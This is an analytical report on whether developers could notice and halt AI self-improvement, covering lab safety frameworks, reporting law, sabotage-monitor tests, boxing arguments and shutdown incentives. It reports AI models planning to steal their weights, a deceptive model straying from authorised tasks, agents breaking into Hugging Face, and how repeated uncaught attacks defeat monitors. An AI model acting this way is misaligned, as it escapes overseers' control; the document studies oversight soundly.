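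Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the lower one when Google has used it to speed up AI development, with "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. It reaches the higher one when it can, at a comparable cost, "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI capabilities. Google does not quantify "substantially", but it sets alert thresholds to warn it that a model may reach a level before the next full assessment. It also uses evidence about the speed of its own research, reasonably assuming that no outside group will try much harder than Google to automate AI research.

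OpenAI's upper threshold for self-improvement, called Critical, requires a larger acceleration. It comes from the second version of the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. A model is Critical if it amounts to a "superhuman research-scientist" agent, or if it brings about a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. If the same calculation starts from the 2024 pace, progress would become five times as fast after about 15 months. If OpenAI then took three more months to confirm that the acceleration had lasted, progress would by then be more than twenty times as fast. In a true explosion, OpenAI would therefore confirm the acceleration too late, and would have to recognise the superhuman researcher before that.

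The companies also differ in what they promise to do. Anthropic says it will keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks on how its models behave, and public risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It says it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that has reached either level or puts it to high-risk internal use. For further development, it requires only adequate security around the weights. OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical, whether or not it plans a release, and its framework calls for halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

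Someone still has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The judgement depended on more subjective assessments than the company wanted. Anthropic responded sensibly, by writing sabotage risk reports for all its most capable new models, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

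OpenAI's experience with cybersecurity shows how uncertain such a call can be even with dramatic evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) also quotes an expert who thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, reported preliminary evidence that the company's coming model Astra might be Critical. In a separate statement, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" capabilities at that level. The company applied the threshold cautiously by treating the danger as real before it had proof.

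Outsiders have less chance to check judgements about self-improvement than about other risks. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's published safety assessment of GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement. The post argues that independent bodies should decide when a model has crossed a threshold, because a company loses money if it has to stop.

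### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers disagree about whether fixed thresholds are a good idea. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to talk about automated AI research. In August and September 2025, they interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

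The interviewers asked about red lines, which they defined as limits that, if crossed, should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Opinion was split. A forecaster objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check, but a model might reach it without speeding up research at all. One researcher at a leading company expected AI to pass any threshold people set now, with little consequence, and the threshold to look silly as a result. Another participant worried that an early red line could block useful work and a late one would be useless when people needed it.

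A former company researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude limit will sometimes stop harmless work, but people who want to continue will find it harder to argue around a number than around a judgement. Almost all participants favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and five clearly preferred it to rigid thresholds.

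Many also doubted that the public would see the most important models. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research for internal use, four expected public release and six thought the answer was more complicated. The paper's abstract gives a higher count, with 17 of 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. Field and colleagues do not explain the difference. The most common reason for expecting secrecy was that a release would help competitors, which came up in 12 interviews. Ten participants mentioned that computing power is scarce and might be more valuable for research than for serving customers. Ten pointed to the pressure to earn revenue and satisfy investors as a reason for public release.

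The study is better evidence of the reasons researchers give than of how common each view is. Only 14 per cent of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. Field and colleagues also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The interviews took place before the large increases in automation that Anthropic reported in 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds.

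### Reporting on models that stay inside the company

Developers often use a model inside the company before releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why this internal deployment is hard to see from outside. When a company sells access to a model, customers complain about it, independent researchers test it and competitors study it. Nobody outside sees a model that only employees use, even though the company may have removed some of its restrictions and given it access to private code or permission to start training runs. An internal model may also change continuously, without the numbered versions of a public product.

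Kwon and Casper examined the main American and European rules as they stood in January 2026. California and New York both passed laws that cover internal use, but the obligations depend on terms such as "extensively" that neither law defines. Developers must send quarterly summaries of the risks, but not the test data behind them, and the laws provide no independent way to verify the summaries. Neither law specifies which changes to a model require an update between reports, so a lot could go unreported if progress sped up.

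Developers must report serious incidents sooner, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These deadlines would not help much if a model improved rapidly and nothing went wrong, because there might be no incident to report. California also protects employees who report problems, which could matter more if an intelligence explosion happened quietly. New York's law lacks this protection, but it requires developers to register, so the state knows who they are.

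European law appears to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for those that exist solely for scientific research and development. But developers must report on a model in detail only when they place it on the market. For an internal system, the main document is a general description of the company's safety framework. A proposed U.S. federal law would let regulators demand code and weights, but they would have to know which company to ask, and the law would allow penalties only for systems that a company released externally.

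In their later paper, Chan, Winter and colleagues still found that mandatory reporting either failed to cover internal AI research adequately or did not specify which indicators companies must report. They suggest standard reports on automation and the pace of progress, and possibly auditors who work inside the companies. American regulators similarly keep inspectors at nuclear power plants.

Creators could notice an intelligence explosion without any of these laws. Better reporting would help if they noticed but told nobody, or if they explained away signs that an outsider would have taken seriously.

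### Logs, staff and automated monitors

A large acceleration would be hard for an entire company to miss. Major training runs are long and expensive, and engineers watch them for problems and step in when they occur. AI systems that do research also leave much better records than human researchers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that these systems produce extensive logs and written reasoning, and that a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. News of a breakthrough would probably spread as well. Participants in the interview study mentioned leaks, staff who move between companies and a culture of boasting about new capabilities.

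This makes it rather implausible that a program could become superintelligent without its makers noticing, at least if it needs large training runs. The argument is weaker for improvements that don't need them, such as better software tools around an existing model. Engineers who watch a run for failures may also have little idea why the resulting model is so good. As automation advances, fewer people may be able to notice self-improvement, because a company may employ fewer researchers and those who remain may lose their detailed knowledge of the code. Chan, Winter and colleagues add that recent models have already become harder to oversee.

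Logs are useful only if somebody reads them, and people could read only a small fraction. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through roughly 160,000 tokens. OpenAI can generate 10 trillion tokens in a day, so reading them all at that rate would take more than 60 million people a day. Reading even one token in 10,000 would take about 6,000 people. Most of that output may not be research, but volumes on this scale explain why Anthropic intends to have AI search its logs.

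A company can test such monitors by telling a model to sabotage research in a controlled setting and counting how often the monitor catches it. Axios, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, describes results from such a test in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitor never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only 8 every time.

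Axios also reports that the monitor caught 50 per cent of the malicious behaviour. This is probably the share of attacks that the monitor caught at least once in ten tries. If the figure refers to the same attacks, it cannot be the success rate over all 400 trials. The monitor caught 8 attacks every time, for 80 successes, and another 12 between one and nine times each, for 12 to 108 more. That makes 92 to 188 successes, or 23 to 47 per cent.

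If the monitor caught 35 per cent of attempts, near the middle of that range, it would have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one of five independent attempts. But the attempts would be independent only if the system kept changing its approach. If it repeated one of the 20 attacks that the monitor never caught, the extra attempts would add little to the chance of an alarm.

Anthropic chose these attacks to be a hard test, so the monitor may do better against ordinary misbehaviour. Companies also improve their monitors, and OpenAI says its current one would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company, only some of which have since been fixed.

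These monitors look for sabotage and other misconduct, but models could improve rapidly without any. If every model did what its developers asked and helped build a better successor, the monitors would have nothing to report, however fast progress became. The developers would have to notice the acceleration in figures on efficiency, computing power and research output, which would look like very good news for the company.

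## Leaving the system's proposals unused

A developer that notices or suspects self-improvement can also leave the system running and ignore its proposals. This milder check works only while proposals actually need human approval before they are used in the next model, and while the people responsible are willing and able to say no.

### An AI that only answers questions

An older version of the idea builds this separation into the system. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. If someone asks it for a better learning algorithm, it returns a description, which people still have to program, test and run. They considered this narrow design because making a superintelligence safe in general had proved much harder than expected, and they found that even an oracle presents considerable challenges.

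An oracle can still affect the world through the people who read its answers. If someone asks it how to build a better oracle and follows the instructions, they have completed a round of self-improvement by hand. The protection comes from people judging the answers, and some answers are much easier to judge than others. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but a new training method may show its faults only after months of use.

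Chalmers also considered an AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own. He thought it might pose fewer risks in responsible hands and could be a useful first step, but he expected the arrangement to be unstable because people would eventually build autonomous systems too. He then considered a stricter arrangement, the "leakproof singularity", in which the creators would run the AI inside a simulated world and watch it, and nothing inside could act on the real world.

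Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof arrangement is impossible, or at least pointless. To get any use from a system, people must at least observe it, and then information leaks out and affects them. They are also able to release it, so a system that can communicate might persuade them to do so, for example by describing the diseases it could cure. Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from leaking in as well, since a system that had read human texts could work out how to influence its observers. He still thought that confining a superintelligence was almost certainly impossible, though the method could allow an initial period of safe observation while the systems were weaker.

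This argument shows that a useful system must have some influence, but not that any amount of influence is enough for runaway growth. People who read a sealed system's design for a successor learn something from it, but the successor does not exist until somebody builds it. Creators can also limit how much information gets out, since a yes-or-no answer carries far less than a thousand-line program. However, they usually want the program. Staff who reject a training method may also remember it in their next job.

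### How much of the work still passes through people

AI companies have not isolated the models that do their research. The most quoted figure on how much they rely on these models comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's shared codebase. The figure excludes rejected code, so it cannot show how often engineers turned Claude's code down.

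The amount of code AI writes is also a poor guide to speed. One guess, in a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company accepts that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, notes that the company's announcement came days after it had filed to sell shares to the public, and that sceptics see such statements as business strategy.

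By August, AI was doing 26 per cent of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. This figure comes closer to measuring the human role. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded the degree of automation on a six-level scale.

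At the level that accounts for the 26 per cent, a person gives general instructions and supervises while AI does most of the work. More than 90 per cent of the work reached at least the level below, where AI and people collaborate, and none was fully autonomous. So a person could in principle have refused the result of any of these tasks. The grades do not measure how closely supervisors checked the results or how often they refused them. They also depend on Claude's judgement of its own role, so a systematic error in that judgement would affect the whole index.

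OpenAI published figures of a different kind in November 2026, in *Research acceleration* (2026). They concern tasks that researchers handed to coding agents, which are models that can run programs and work through a job step by step. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed these shares without human intervention:

| Estimated time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
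|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 46 per cent in the top row covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and they presumably kept back many that they expected to go badly, so it is not the share of OpenAI's research that AI did. The remaining 54 per cent may include tasks that an agent finished with help. The hours are estimates, and the averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates, such as 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI also said that humans are "still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

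An earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), gives more detail about what people still did. They set the research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An AI program judged success here too, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome it could not determine.

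People may not be the ones choosing what to do next for much longer. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. It judged the model's answer better 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for the best of April 2026. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly, these results do not show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers, but the improvement over five months is more informative.

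Outsiders have so far been able to add little to these figures. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic gave METR much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

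### When reviewers cannot keep up

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Suppose a company's AI systems at first make 1,000 proposals a month, exactly as many as its reviewers can check, and the number of proposals then doubles every two months.

| Month | Proposals a month | Share that people check |
|---|---|---|
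| 0 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 50% |
| 4 | 4,000 | 25% |
| 6 | 8,000 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 16,000 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 32,000 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 64,000 | 1.6% |

After a year, the number of proposals has doubled six times, and reviewers can check only 1/64 of them. Tools that let each reviewer work twice as fast would delay this decline by only two months. The two-month doubling time is an assumption, and probably a fast one. Code per engineer at Anthropic has risen eightfold, or three doublings. Nearly all of that rise has come since the start of 2025, which works out to a doubling about every five or six months. At that rate, reviewers who began by checking every proposal would still check about a fifth to a quarter of them after a year.

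If the company leaves unchecked proposals unused, review is a surprisingly strong limit on growth. Extra AI researchers then add nothing, because the reviewers approve no more proposals than before, and the feedback that drives an explosion stops. In the equation for software progress, with β at 1, each doubling would take twice as long as the last. This leaves out the possibility that better systems would make each approved proposal more valuable. Using a fixed fraction of all proposals is a much weaker limit. A company that used one in ten at random would progress more slowly, but r would stay the same, and progress would still accelerate if r were above 1.

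Under the strict rule, however, the company would be discarding 63,000 proposals a month by month 12, most of them probably good. It would be tempted to adopt them all and check a sample.

Sampling works well for common faults but usually misses rare ones. If one proposal in a hundred is defective, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten defective ones, and the company will learn that it has a problem. If only ten of the 64,000 proposals would do serious harm, the sample has about a 15 per cent chance of including any of them, and the reviewer still has to recognise it. A company can improve these odds by checking every change to its training code or its monitors and sampling the rest, provided that it can tell which proposals are dangerous.

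At present AI does much of that sorting. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 records of its agents' work each week, and that about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, go to people. These are checks for misconduct, and engineers review code separately, but they show how little human attention is available once agents work at this scale. A different Anthropic monitor examines actions before an agent carries them out. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 refusals that no person had to make. The block rate does not show how many other actions the monitor should have stopped.

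Anthropic also has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. When the company tested this reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the reviewer would have caught about a third of them. All of these bugs had got past the people and tests in place at the time, so the result is good evidence that an automated reviewer helps human ones, but it is much weaker evidence that it could replace them. A model may overlook the same faults when checking code as when writing it. Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved challenge, and they warn that a system with the wrong goals could "poison" the development of its successors. A reviewer with the same goals as the system that wrote the code would offer little protection.

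People might become less skilled at reviewing changes, and fewer might be available to do it. Engineers learn to recognise a bad change largely by making changes themselves, and one Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours for colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. Attendance may have fallen simply because agents solved the routine problems, leaving the experts free for harder ones. None of this evidence measures whether staff understand their systems less well than before. A company worried about that could have some staff keep writing code by hand, though this would slow their work.

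### Why useful proposals are hard to refuse

In Chalmers's story, the system persuades people to let it out by promising great benefits. Today's models don't need to make such promises, because people can already see the benefits. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Refusing such fixes means giving up a definite benefit now to avoid an uncertain danger later. A company also has to consider what its competitors will do with similar proposals.

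Creators might try to accept ordinary help from the system and refuse only self-improvement, but the two are hard to separate. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude traced the fault to a single debugging setting in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days. This was maintenance, but it also brought the next model closer. Banning everything that helps build a successor would rule out such repairs, while banning only major changes would still allow thousands of small ones, and Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from small steps.

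Refusal is even harder with safety research, because a developer that rejected all AI research on principle would also reject work that might make later systems easier to control. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had reached 23 in about a week. The agents reached 97 after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

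Refusing to use one model does not necessarily leave its computers idle. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra fell by 59 per cent in the training work OpenAI analysed, and researchers moved about 85 per cent of that lost computing power to other models. A developer that wants to slow the self-improvement loop by ignoring one system must therefore also decide what other systems may do with the computing power this frees.

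## Whether a developer would choose to stop

A developer that cannot check all of its system's proposals, and is unwilling to discard them, can still stop the system. Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be somebody's unwillingness to go through with it. Writing in 2010, he could only guess how developers would behave. By the end of 2026, they had made conditional promises, kept some models from the public and slightly slowed their own work. These decisions are some evidence of whether a developer would stop, but they all required giving up much less than halting a self-improving system would.

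### What developers have promised and done

People who build AI would suffer in a disaster along with everyone else, and many of them are worried about one. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and their number later reached 1,171. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, who would presumably have a say if their companies considered a halt. But signing a statement is easy, and this one did not commit anyone to stopping.

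The companies' promises come with conditions. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt only once a model is Critical and lacks adequate safeguards. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) promised that "we would stop", whatever rivals did, if Anthropic no longer believed that it was possible to build AI safely. In the same sentence, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His condition for stopping sets a high bar, because someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent still believes that safe AI is possible.

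Developers have also held models back. Stokel-Walker recounts that Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April 2026 but declined to release it to the public because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. The concern was reasonable, since Mythos found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of a project to protect important software.

However, Anthropic went on using Mythos itself. In March, before the public had heard of the model, the company's researchers were already using it, and they typically estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. In April, on a test that Anthropic gives all its new models, Mythos made the code that trains a small AI model run about 52 times as fast. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4 had made it run about three times as fast, and a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times.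 Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was. Withholding Mythos from the public protected the world's software but did nothing to interrupt recursive self-improvement, because the people building its successor still had full use of it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a closer parallel, because the problem was the model's own conduct. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped a release planned for October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers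 waited only a few weeks longer for a better model. A company that shelves a release can also still use the model for research.

OpenAI has suspended a training run, and Anthropic has postponed one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on Amodei's second essay, Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, at $83 each, and the price had briefly fallen below that. On the morning the delay was announced, the shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, to $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not see the delay as ruinous.

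### Why the decision tends to come late

A powerful AI system will probably be earning a lot of money by the time someone proposes stopping it. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it is hard to get companies to shut off their revenue, and that the companies have already explained away many warning signs. Developers have repeatedly observed models planning to steal their own weights. They left the models online, concluding that the models were too incompetent to succeed or had behaved this way only because the test was contrived.

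Those explanations may well have been correct, and a failed attempt in an artificial test is a poor reason to withdraw a product that millions of people use. But the excuse of incompetence becomes less true as models improve, and a company that has accepted it many times may not notice when it stops applying. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra counts somewhat against Yudkowsky and Soares, since OpenAI did treat bad test results as a reason to hold a model back. However, canceling a launch is easier than switching off a product that customers already pay for.

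In *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, Steve Newman used past emergencies to consider whether anyone would attempt a shutdown, leaving aside whether it would work. NASA's leaders launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite explicit warnings about the cold weather, and everyone aboard died. The mayor of New Orleans resisted calls for a mandatory evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived, and more than 70,000 people were unable to leave. NASA later left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached because moving it would have disrupted the schedule. By the time the forecast was clearly bad, it was too late to move the rocket.

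In all these cases, the people in charge had familiar reasons to carry on, while the reason to stop was unfamiliar and uncertain. Newman adds that a correct decision to stop can look like a mistake afterwards. If NASA had delayed Challenger's launch, there would have been no explosion to show that the delay was necessary. This also weakens the examples as evidence. Postponed launches and timely evacuations rarely become famous, so a list of disasters can't show how often people stop when they should.

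Newman thinks AI would be an even harder case, because stopping it would hurt particular people, such as employees with shares and customers who rely on the system, while the benefit to everyone on Earth would be avoiding an unknown chance of an unknown disaster. The journalist Peter Hall put the question to several experts for *What even is an AI kill switch?*, published in September 2026. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation thought a local cut-off switch was easy to build, but "the incentives are just not aligned" for anyone to use it. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a research centre on AI at Berkeley, said people might have to decide before they had all the information.

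When information is incomplete, everyone has a respectable reason to wait. Newman illustrates this with an invented story about a company whose AI agents start acquiring more servers than their tasks need. Customers are happy, so the managers do nothing. Then somebody finds thousands of agents that no customer is using, and the company keeps this quiet while it works on a fix. By the time the engineers recommend a shutdown, thousands of businesses depend on the product, and the board asks for another 24 hours of investigation. The story is believable because each delay seems sensible at the time.

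Newman's main real example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. The board had the authority to remove him, and three directors had come to think that they could not govern him. Once they had the fourth vote they needed, they acted quickly and in secret, for fear that the fourth director would change his mind. They never gave a convincing explanation. Senior employees were about to receive multimillion-dollar payouts from a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's departure would have ended the sale. Newman concludes that the button worked, but that other people pressured the board into reversing its decision.

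A reader commented below the essay that Newman had this backwards. The reader argued that people supported the board at first because they presumed Altman had done something bad, and turned against it only when it became clear that there was "no actual reason". On this view, switching off an AI would work for anyone who had a good reason to do it.

The objection is fair. According to an account by the journalist Ezra Klein that Newman quotes, the dismissal was not about safety, so it is a poor guide to how a board with strong evidence of danger would fare. But a board that suspects runaway self-improvement may struggle to give a reason that satisfies outsiders. It may have a steep graph of research output, some odd logs and the opinion of a few worried engineers, while the people who would lose money from a halt will have exact figures for their losses.

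Newman therefore suggests giving the decision to an independent body, probably part of government, instead of the company. He compares this body to the range safety officer who decides when to destroy a rocket that has gone off course. That officer has no stake in the launch and follows rules written in advance. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School likewise told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer". Newman admits that clear criteria for stopping an AI would be difficult to write. Even with all his precautions, he considers shutting it down "an extremely questionable safety plan".

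### Fear of rivals

A developer may want to stop but believe that stopping would make things worse. When Chalmers discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, they considered whether the US government might try to prevent the creation of AI because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power would create AI first. Greater-than-human AI would seem far more dangerous to the US government if China controlled it than if the US did.

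This was an informal discussion, and it is little evidence of what any government would do. But some people who run AI companies now reason the same way. Amodei wants AI development to slow down, but one reason he gives for not halting it altogether is the need to stop authoritarian states from building AI first.

The British government made a milder version of this argument in September 2026. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, had proposed giving a minister emergency power to turn off data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk, Computer Weekly reported. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). A spokesperson explained to the BBC that blocking access to models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (quoted in Slashdot, 2026,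 *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that such a switch would do little to protect people in Britain from superintelligence built in America.

This argument is right about foreign developers, but it is a weaker answer to Sobel's proposal, which would also have covered data centres. If a dangerous system were running in a British data centre, turning it off would achieve something whatever other countries did.

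### When stopping pays

A simple rule shows how these motives fit together. Let p be the chance of disaster if the developer continues, q the chance if it stops and its rivals go on, D the loss from a disaster, and C the cost of stopping. A developer that continues has an expected loss of pD. One that stops has an expected loss of qD and also pays C. Stopping is therefore better if

(p − q)D > C.

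Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 5 per cent and stopping costs $50 billion. The table varies the other two quantities.

| Situation | q | D | (p − q)D | Stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are no rivals | 0% | $10 trillion | $500 billion | Yes |
| Rivals keep most of the risk alive | 4% | $10 trillion | $100 billion | Yes |
| Rivals keep nearly all of it alive | 4.6% | $10 trillion | $40 billion | No |
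| Rivals are more dangerous | 6% | $10 trillion | −$100 billion | No |
| The developer counts only its own losses | 4% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | No |

The answer changes when q passes 4.5 per cent. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI disaster to within half a percentage point, so a developer that wants to continue can always find a defensible estimate that lets it continue. The fourth row shows the West Point argument that if rivals really are more dangerous, stopping does harm even when the developer loses nothing by stopping.

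Suppose that halting removes the developer's own 5 per cent risk, but that a rival may then run an identical risk. A q of 4 per cent means an 80 per cent chance that a rival does so, and a q of 4.6 per cent means a 92 per cent chance. Stopping is the better choice as long as that chance is below 90 per cent. On these figures, the developer would have to be nearly certain that somebody else would build the AI anyway, rather than just think it probable, to have a good enough reason to continue.

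Disagreement about p matters just as much. If the likelihood that a rival takes over stays at 80 per cent, two executives who disagree only about p can still reach opposite decisions. Stopping is worth $40 billion to an executive who puts p at 2 per cent and $60 billion to one who puts it at 3 per cent. It is hard to imagine a test result that would settle their disagreement.

The choice of D depends on whose losses count. Investors valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion in 2026. A company worth that much, and concerned only with its own value, would merely break even by stopping at a cost of $50 billion, even if it had no rivals and could remove the whole 5 per cent risk. Most of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people, which is a good argument for giving someone else a say in the decision. Stopping is also less worthwhile if the disaster would be smaller. In September, Amodei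 (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If D is $500 billion, removing a 5 per cent risk is worth $25 billion, half the cost of stopping.

If D includes the whole world's losses, C should include the whole world's lost benefits. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, $50 billion is far too low an estimate of the cost of a long halt, though it may be too high for a halt of a few weeks.

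The rule can also account for delay, which lowers the probability w that an attempted halt succeeds. If a failed attempt leaves the danger as it was, stopping is worth w(p − q)D. With q at 4 per cent, that falls below $50 billion once w is less than a half. A developer that waits for better evidence while its system spreads may therefore never find stopping worthwhile, because by the time p looks high enough, w is too low.

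The rule treats stopping as final, but most of the proposals are for temporary pauses or slower progress. Their main attraction is that researchers could use the time to reduce p itself. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He believes today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

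### Getting rivals to stop as well

If rivals stop too, q falls. C also falls, because the developer no longer gives up its lead. A coordinated pause can therefore make sense for companies that would each think it foolish to pause alone. Anthropic made this case in June 2026, writing that one company could pause immediately but that this would mostly change who was in front. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and promised to help build the systems needed to do so.

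According to Anthropic, a pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification is possible, but noted that such arrangements took decades to build. A training run is also much easier to hide than a missile silo because the computers have many innocent uses, and a developer that secretly continued while the others paused could take the lead.

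*Pacing the Frontier* made a more modest request. It said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for a pause. One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

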